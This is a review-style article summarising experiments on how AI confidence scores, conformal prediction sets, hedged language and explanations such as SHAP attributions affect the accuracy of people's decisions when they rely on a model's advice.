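People shown uninformative confidence scores ended up about as accurate as the AI, while people shown the most informative scores were much more accurate than it. The AI that was right 55% of the time, about as often as participants working alone, helped them significantly more than the three AIs with higher accuracy but lower sensitivity.

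Two features of the experiment made the scores unusually easy to use. Participants saw the correct answer after every round, so they could learn what a high or low score meant. Every animation also had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so the colours were no closer in number when the score was low. The assumption behind the doctor's 84 therefore probably held.

Real models and people often find the same cases hard, but they also differ in useful ways. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Li and Steyvers, combined people's labels for distorted photographs with the outputs of 20 versions of image classifiers. The accuracy of the combinations correlated closely with the formula's predictions (r = 0.92). However, a statistical rule chose between the two labels, using calibration curves that an ordinary user would not have.

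### Better reliance without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people and the model struggled with the same cases. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, they made predictions for 40 people and decided each time whether to keep their own answer or use the model's. Half of the workers also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which gave the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people.

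Workers who did not see the scores switched to the model about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw them switched much more often when the score was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, meaning that people trust the model more when it is more likely to be right. But final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

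In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, although its lead was smaller when its confidence was low, so the workers would not have gained by overruling its low-confidence answers. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already and had little to gain from switching to its answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores could improve decisions if people knew things the model did not. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, since only 36 people saw the scores.

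*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which confidence scores on individual cases had little effect on trust, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves had a larger effect. Giving the scores little weight is reasonable if they have low sensitivity, but it wastes the information in good scores.

### Scores that mislead

If people follow confident advice, they should make more mistakes when that confidence is misplaced. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a supposed AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still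 better than the roughly 26% that participants in a pilot study solved alone.

The researchers called the label calibrated on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was miscalibrated, showing low confidence for right advice or high confidence for wrong advice. The remaining five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the puzzles with miscalibrated labels.

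The word "calibrated" has an unusual meaning here. A model whose 90% scores are calibrated is still wrong on one in ten of those answers, and this scheme would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. The experiment compared labels that were always high for right answers and low for wrong ones with labels that were always the reverse. This is closer to a test of metacognitive sensitivity, with a much more extreme contrast than any real model would produce.

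Much of the difference arises because people tended to follow advice labelled "high" confidence and reject advice labelled "low". Fregosi and colleagues used an index to measure how people who had started with a wrong answer responded to correct advice. Values above 1 mean that they rejected it more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the label was "high" and 5.96 when it was "low". Most first answers were probably wrong, so people had much more to gain from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and the "low" label kept many of them from making that gain.

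People also gave up a right answer after wrong advice more often when the advice came with high confidence. A similar index for this kind of switch was 0.46 for high confidence, 0.14 for low and 0.07 for medium. All three are below 1, so people who had solved a puzzle usually kept their answer even when confident advice contradicted it.

The size of the 20-point gain is uncertain for other reasons. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label. If the puzzles with calibrated labels were easier to check, or more of them came with correct advice, accuracy would have risen more on those puzzles regardless of the labels. No group saw the advice without a label, so the experiment can't show whether even the calibrated labels were better than no label.

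Participants rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.48 when the advice had high confidence and 1.87 when it had low confidence. Calibration made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 for calibrated labels and 2.09 for miscalibrated ones. A company that chose its displays based on such ratings would therefore have a reason to prefer an overconfident model.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that making a model seem more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy, a result that Fregosi and colleagues contrast with their own. One possible reason is that people often give good advice too little weight, and an exaggerated score can bring them closer to the right amount. The exaggeration would also make it harder for them to resist the model's mistakes.

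The format of a confidence score can matter too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to ten customer emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed its confidence in them as decimals or as traffic lights. For two emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

For one of these emails, the decimals were 0.50 and 0.24, and the traffic lights were yellow for the wrong reply and red for the right one. Fifty-one of the 53 people with decimals chose correctly, compared with 43 of the 51 with traffic lights. For the other email, the decimals were 0.57 and 0.43 and both lights were yellow. This time, 35 of the 53 people with decimals chose correctly, compared with 45 of the 51 with traffic lights. Colours can exaggerate or hide a difference between two scores, depending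 on where the designer puts the boundary between colours. But there was only one email of each kind, so other features of the emails could explain the results.

### Confidence that spreads from the model to the person

The switching rule requires the doctor to compare the model's score with her own chance of being right. In practice, she has to estimate that chance from her own confidence, which the model may already have influenced. Earlier research on groups found that people who work together come to express similar levels of confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when people work with a model.

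Their 270 participants made the same kind of income predictions as Zhang's workers. They made 40 alone, then 40 with a model, then another 40 alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence on each case before seeing the model's. The model was right on 80% of these cases and its average confidence was 80.4%, so its confidence matched its accuracy overall.

Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the model's during the middle stage. The effect was weaker in the last stage, but their confidence was still closer to the model's than at the start. Some people who began more confident than the model became less confident. The shift was about the same whether people could revise their answers, an automatic rule chose the more confident answer, or they only watched the model decide. It was smaller among people who learned after each case whether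 they had been right.

This drift made most participants' confidence a worse match for their accuracy. They were right only about 64% of the time without the model. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving towards its 80% confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The drift helped the 25 overconfident participants who were more confident than the model.

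A participant who is right on 64% of cases but thinks she is right on 70% would correctly follow a model that shows a calibrated score of 75%. If her confidence rose to 78%, she would keep her own answer and do worse. Consistent with this, when the model acted as an adviser, people with poorer calibration rejected right advice more often (r = 0.34) and made less accurate final decisions (r = −0.22), although they also followed wrong advice less often. These correlations are modest, and other differences between participants could explain them. Everyone in the experiment saw the model's confidence, so it is also unclear how much people's own confidence would have changed with practice alone.

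### Telling people why the model is unsure, and what they can add

A low confidence score does not tell a doctor whether she could do better than the model. One way to help her is to say whether the model's uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments on this question, with people estimating house prices using a model's advice. In one, the researchers attributed the model's uncertainty either to chance or to a lack of knowledge, and in the other they split it into the two parts and showed both. They also examined how people's existing beliefs about a price interacted with each kind of uncertainty.

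The label should matter most to people who know something about the subject themselves. Suppose a model gives a wide price range for a house because it learned from few similar houses. An estate agent who has sold several of them has good reason to prefer her own estimate. She doesn't have that reason if the range is wide because buyers' tastes vary, since that affects her estimate too. A buyer who knows nothing about local prices should rely on the model about equally in both cases, so a label that made him rely on it less could make his estimates worse.

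The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate cleanly. Holstein and colleagues count features missing from the data, such as something unique about a particular house, as a source of chance variation. Adding the missing feature to the data could reduce that uncertainty, though adding more examples would not. A real estate agent visiting the house can see the feature, but if the tool labels the uncertainty as chance, she may wrongly conclude that she has nothing to add.

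Another approach is to teach people what they and the model are each good at. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) compared recommendations alone, recommendations with a display of the model's uncertainty, and the same display with guidance on the capabilities of people and the AI. The uncertainty display alone did not improve joint decisions or people's understanding of the model. With the guidance, people were significantly better at sticking to their own answers when they were right, and overall performance improved somewhat. In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to influence performance, while people's skill with numbers did not. Zhang's workers, who adjusted their reliance to the scores but gained nothing from it, also seem to have understood the numbers well enough, but they needed to know whether their own answers to the doubtful cases were any better than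 the model's.

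## Sets of possible answers and uncertainty put into words

A model can also convey uncertainty by listing more than one answer. A doctor might see "melanoma or mole" instead of "melanoma, 60%". Researchers call such a list a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that, compared with a single answer and a score, a set may make it clearer that several labels fit the evidence. The list can also vary in length, so the doctor might see one diagnosis for a clear photograph and four for an unclear one.

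### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which labels go on the list. It works with any trained classifier, but the developer needs some held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in the model's training. Suppose the developer wants 90% coverage, meaning that at least 90% of sets contain the right answer. The simplest version has three steps:

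1. Run the model on each held-out case and subtract the probability it gives to the correct label from 1. A high result, or score, means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (number of held-out cases + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new case, list every label whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

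With 99 held-out photographs, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. The table applies this rule to two new photographs.

| Diagnosis | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 88% | 36% |
| Mole | 7% | 31% |
| Benign keratosis (a harmless growth) | 3% | 18% |
| Basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) | 1% | 9% |
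| Other | 1% | 6% |
| **Set** | Melanoma | Melanoma, mole, benign keratosis |

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. There is therefore a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90 and the correct label passes the threshold.

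This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If the model is overconfident, its mistakes on the held-out cases produce high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger. Even a poor model can reach 90% coverage, but only with sets too large to be very useful.

The 90% is an average over all cases, and coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs are sharp and 20 are blurred. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 78 of the sharp photographs and 12 of the blurred ones, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for the blurred ones. A doctor who assumes that the list for a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis will be too confident. Developers can check coverage for each group they know about, but the doctor's patient may belong to a group that nobody checked.

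The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the held-out ones, because a new case's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. In the Tschandl experiment, for example, a threshold chosen on the curated images would probably have left out the right diagnosis for more than 10% of the patients' own photographs, on which the model was less accurate.

### Sets compared with lists of fixed length

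Even when a set is reliable, it may not be clear how a person should use it. A council that knows the chance of ice can work out whether to salt the road, but a set containing both "ice" and "no ice" doesn't give it that probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes the best use of a set as underdefined and discusses several strategies people might follow.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from the varying length of the sets. They gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched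 the coverage of the lists and the sets, and told participants the coverage. The sets were shorter on average, with 1.7 labels for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names.

In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people shown three labels. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When the researchers made the conformal sets for this task slightly longer, at 2.8 labels on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Sets helped most when they contained only one label.

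People with conformal sets classified names significantly faster than both other groups. No other difference in time was significant, though the people with no help were the fastest on the emotion task. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by having fewer labels to consider.

The model's top guess was right 67.2% of the time on emotions and 91.1% on names, but no group in this experiment saw it alone. People shown sets were less accurate than this on both tasks, so they would have done better to copy the top guess. When a set had several labels, they couldn't tell which one was the top guess because the researchers hid the order and the probabilities.

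### Sets compared with a top guess

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did compare prediction sets with the model's top guess. The 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top guess with a confidence score, its top ten guesses with scores, or a conformal set without scores. The researchers designed the sets to contain the correct label for 95% of images.

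Four of each person's images were ordinary photographs, like those the researchers had used to choose the threshold. The other 12 were altered with heavy blur, artificial snow or artificial frost. The researchers counted an image as hard if the model gave the correct label a probability below about one half. The table shows people's estimated accuracy with each display.

| Images | Average set length | Top guess | Ten guesses | Set |
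|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For easy images, the top guess was always right, so the extra labels only gave people more wrong answers to choose from. For the hard altered images with shorter sets, the top guess was never right. Ten guesses included the right label for 60% of these images, and the sets included it for 90%. Sets therefore had the advantage when the top guess was often wrong but the set still contained the right answer. Their advantage on hard ordinary images is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

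A list of possible answers can be of little help even when it contains the right one. On the hard altered images with longer sets, people had to search an average of 91 labels and were no more accurate than people who saw no predictions (51.1% against 52.2%). People who saw the top guess or the ten guesses were less accurate than those who saw no predictions.

The sets included the right answer for at least 90% of the altered images in the experiment because they became much longer, but nothing guaranteed this. With other samples of altered images, the researchers found that the figure was typically nearer 80%. People might gain less from sets that miss the right answer more often.

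On hard ordinary images, people shown sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 answers, but 52.8% when they averaged 52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long lists take too much mental effort. However, the longer sets came with different images, which people may have found harder or easier for other reasons. People who saw no predictions were right on 23.6% of the hard altered images with shorter sets and 52.2% of those with longer sets.

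People were poor judges of how much the displays helped them. Each display raised the average bonus by about 90 cents to a dollar, compared with no predictions. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, participants gave average answers between $1.70 and $1.84. The group with sets gained the most but was not willing to pay more than the others.

### Making people choose from the set

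People in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues could choose an answer outside the set, and they did so about as often as its stated coverage implied. With 92% coverage, for example, they chose from the set 92% of the time. The same share of sets contained the right answer, but people may have gone outside the set when the right answer was in it.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when people can't choose an answer outside the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted images into 16 categories such as boat, truck and dog. In the strict version, people could choose only a label from the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any label.

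In the strict version, accuracy depends on two quantities:

accuracy = coverage × share of right answers when the set contains the right label

If every set had only the model's top label, people's accuracy would equal the model's 84.8%. If every set had all 16 labels, it would equal the 76.0% that people achieved alone. Sets of intermediate size can lead to higher accuracy than either. For example, if 96% of sets contained the right label and people chose it from 94% of those sets, they would be right on about 90% of images.

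The strict version led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every set length that gave competitive results. People using the lenient version sometimes found the right answer when it wasn't in the set, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. The experiment also gives better evidence on the effect of length, because the researchers showed the same images with sets of different lengths. When a set contained the right label, people chose it more often if the set was shorter, except on very easy images.

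In the strict version, a person who would have recognised the right label has to give a wrong answer if the set leaves it out. Suppose someone would label 76 of 100 images correctly alone and 90 with a strict set. She might have gained 16 right answers and lost 2 that she would have got without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count those 2 lost answers as harm.

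Every version that removed any labels caused some harm, and the most accurate versions caused harm on more than 1% of images. Straitouri and colleagues developed a method for choosing sets that keeps the harm below a limit, using only records of people working alone. The method assumes that anyone who finds the right label in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. This seems reasonable, but nobody can test it directly, because seeing an image with one list could affect how a person labels it with the other.

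The participants were online workers and the images showed everyday things. A system that stops a doctor from entering the right diagnosis would be harder to justify, even if it raised average accuracy.

### Doubt expressed in words

Language models answer in sentences, so they can hedge as a person would. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. This is perhaps because the impersonal phrase could mean that the whole subject is uncertain, rather than this answer in particular.

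A hedge at the start of an answer does not show which part is doubtful. A model's answer about a listeria infection might be right about what the bacterium is but wrong about how long symptoms take to appear. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking uncertainty in more detail helps. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that got four of the eight right. They could follow links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding.

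Everyone saw the same answers, with one of four displays. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw the "relation" display, a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last group saw individual words, or tokens, shaded in red, with darker shades for those to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

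| Display | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Tokens | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the token display significantly changed how often people agreed with the model, raising agreement by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Because the model was right half the time, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

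Marking doubtful words made people agree more, which may seem odd. A word's probability partly reflects the choice of wording, since a model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" even when the facts are not in doubt. A model can also assign high probability to the words of a false claim. The claim then has little shading, which a reader could take as a sign that it is true.

The relation display mainly reduced how often people checked answers. People who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the arguments and scores in the diagram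 came from the same model as the answer, so they did not provide an independent check.

Less checking did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because checking was not very effective. One participant reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word shading came from the model's probabilities, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its uncertainty. A bar, a diagram and coloured text also look very different. The researchers wanted each display to resemble those in current use, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences in results.

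### Explaining why the model is uncertain

A model can also generate text explaining why it is uncertain. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues published a method that does this for fact-checking, which is included in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The method finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, selects those that most affect the model's certainty, and has the model describe their effect.

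In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, another saw reasons for its verdict, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

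| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. They suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations, since nearly everyone opened at least some of it.

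Some of the explanations were also confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the model judged it false with 31% certainty. This percentage came from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts, but a reader might take it to mean that the claim had a 69% chance of being true. The explanation also cited the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support for the claim, although they came from a sentence denying that a professor had said this. Some participants described the explanations of uncertainty as contradictory.

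Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. People did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often, so they may have skipped documents they didn't need. Real fact-checking tools might be less safe, because the researchers had reviewed every explanation and edited some that left out the relevant passages or the certainty percentage.

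## Explanations that show features, rules or similar cases

The explanations in the fact-checking experiment gave reasons for the model's uncertainty. More often, explanations describe how a model reached its answer, and many use numbers, colours or pictures instead of sentences. Developers hope that a doctor who can see the reasons for a diagnosis will notice when those reasons are bad and overrule the model.

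### What each kind of explanation shows

Suppose a model adds up points for a spot on a patient's skin. It gives 3 points if the spot is asymmetric, 2 if its border is irregular and 1 for each colour, and it classifies any spot with at least 6 points as melanoma. The patient's spot is asymmetric, with a smooth border and four colours, so it scores 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. If the screen shows these weights, the doctor can work out the model's answer for this spot or any other. Researchers call a model like this clear or transparent, and use the term "black box" for one whose workings the user can't see.

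Many models have far too many weights to display. A feature attribution instead gives the amount that each feature added to or subtracted from the output in one case. A common method called SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the present output among the features. For a model that only adds up points, the calculation is simple:

attribution = weight × (value in this case − average value)

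Suppose that 40% of the spots in the hospital's records are asymmetric, 30% have an irregular border, and the average spot has two colours. The average score is then 3.8, and the attributions account for the other 3.2 points of the patient's score.

| Feature | Weight | This spot | Average spot | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | +1.8 |
| Irregular border | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
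| Number of colours | 1 | 4 | 2 | +2.0 |

For more complicated models, SHAP estimates the attributions by changing the feature values and recording how the output changes.

An explanation can also be a rule, such as "the model classifies every asymmetric spot with at least three colours as melanoma". A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different answer. For example, if this spot had two colours instead of four, it would have scored 5 and the model would have classified it as a mole.

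Image models work from pixels, so their attributions are usually heat maps. One way to make a heat map is to cover each patch of the photograph in turn and measure how far the predicted probability of melanoma falls. The patches that cause the largest falls when covered get the brightest colours. Another kind of explanation shows the doctor similar old photographs with their diagnoses.

An attribution describes the model's computation and is not evidence that the answer is right. A harmless mole and a melanoma with the same asymmetry, border and colours would get the same attributions. An explanation can expose a mistake, for example if the brightest part of a heat map is a ruler at the edge of the photograph, but a model can give a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible. Similar cases can provide evidence about the answer because they include the diagnoses of real patients, but only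 if the photographs are alike in ways that matter for the diagnosis. Similar images did not improve accuracy in the Tschandl experiment.

### Seeing the model's weights

If explanations help people notice mistakes, a model simple enough to show in full should help the most. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of flats in New York.

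The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. One group had no model. The other four groups saw a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The researchers built the models so that their rounded predictions for ordinary flats were identical, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice flats, participants assessed 12 more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

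People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model were in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. Doing so could have made them more accurate on ordinary flats, where the model outperformed them on average.

The researchers used the last two flats to test whether people would notice a large mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were much too high. People with a clear model could see this weight, which gave them the information needed to spot the problem. Even so, they stayed closer to the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat than people with an opaque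 model did. For the two-bathroom flat, they made larger errors than people with an opaque model, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

A second experiment, with prices reduced to a tenth of their original level, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model also made larger errors on ordinary flats than people with the other models.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was odd about the flat. The remaining two experiments support this. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who later saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments did. In the other, some participants saw a note that a flat had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost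 disappeared.

The finding about mistakes depends on only two unusual flats, one of which had no true price. It shows that people can miss a large error even when the weight that caused it is on the screen. It is weaker evidence about how often this would happen with other models.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations, the model was usually much more accurate than its users, so users could have improved just by following it more often. In one of these experiments, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model and its explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so letting it decide without people would have been more accurate.

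Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some of those with AI help saw only the model's answer and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in reviews and gave a short written argument for logic questions.

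In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the model alone. They achieved this with the confidence score, and none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers also tried highlighting words that supported the other answer. In a pilot experiment with beer reviews, this misled people less than highlighting only words that supported the model's answer. One review began with praise and ended negatively, so a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped before the end.

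### When checking is cheaper than solving

Highlighted words save a careful reader little effort, because she still has to read the whole review to know whether the model is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is why so many explanations fail. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

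chance that the model is wrong × value of correcting the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose a model is wrong on one question in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. Someone who could find and correct every mistake would gain an average of 10 cents per question, so she should check if she would be willing to do the work for less than that. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking gains her a fifth of a cent, and she may reasonably accept whatever the model suggests. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if checking with it takes much less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

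Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right on 80% of the mazes. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

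The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the 50 × 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. This fits the account, since tracing a line through a large maze is much easier than searching for the way out.

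A route is less useful if it is difficult to follow. When people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right..."), they accepted wrong answers more often than with the highlighted route, and about as often as with no explanation. Participants who saw a version in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall never accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each maze they solved than when they earned 1 cent. In the final experiment, people valued the explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

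Mazes are an unusually favourable test for explanations. The highlighted route shows whether the answer is right, and in these experiments it was never misleading. The blue version is even less realistic, because software that can detect when a route crosses a wall could reject the answer itself.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares mazes to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are quick to check but may take a very long time to find. Likewise, finding the answer to a factual question in an encyclopedia may take a while, but a person who sees the right sentence from a trusted source can confirm the answer at once.

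Fok sorts 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the 24 where it did not. In those three, they also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

This pattern is striking, but the cases were classified after the results were known, and deciding what counts as a check involves some judgement. Bansal and colleagues had listed one of the five favourable cases, an experiment with trivia questions, as showing no joint gain because the AI was better than top players. The mazes are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and predicted most of the results in advance.

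### When the explanation cannot be checked

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. An explanation might show that three earlier arrests raised the model's risk score. The judge can confirm the arrests in the file, but she can't determine from the explanation what this defendant will do. If the account is right, explanations should help little here.

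The evidence so far is consistent with this. None of the experiments on reoffending in Fok's list found that people and AI together did better than either alone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had AI advice and explanations with people who had no help. In the experiment with the worst result, people who predicted reoffending with the help of an AI's predictions and decision rules were less accurate than people working alone.

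An explanation that people can't check may still affect how they see the model. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP attributions for the car's features. The researchers altered some of the data so that the model was right only half the time.

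Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. After the task, they rated how well they understood the model's reasoning, how competent the model was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who saw attributions felt they understood the reasoning better.

People who felt they understood the model better made slightly more harmful switches overall. They tended to rate the model as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both ratings were linked to more harmful switches. Among people who gave the model similar ratings for competence and responsibility, however, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model, the link through competence was +0.21, the link through responsibility was +0.22 and the direct link was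 −0.26, for a total of +0.17.

Responsibility could plausibly have played a part, since people who hold the model responsible for mistakes have less reason to look for them. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not participants' feelings about the model. Participants who often followed the model might have rated it as more responsible afterwards to justify doing so. The explanations themselves were only weakly associated with harmful switches (r = 0.105), which could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

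### Explanations for doctors

Explanations help people check a model's answer more for medical images than for reoffending, but less than for mazes. If a model highlights part of a spot and labels it "irregular border", a dermatologist can look at the border and decide whether she agrees. This lets her check one step of the argument, though it doesn't prove that the spot is a melanoma.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this kind with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half moles, with a model's diagnosis on the screen. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the model's diagnosis again, but also saw the names of the features it had detected and outlines showing where they were.

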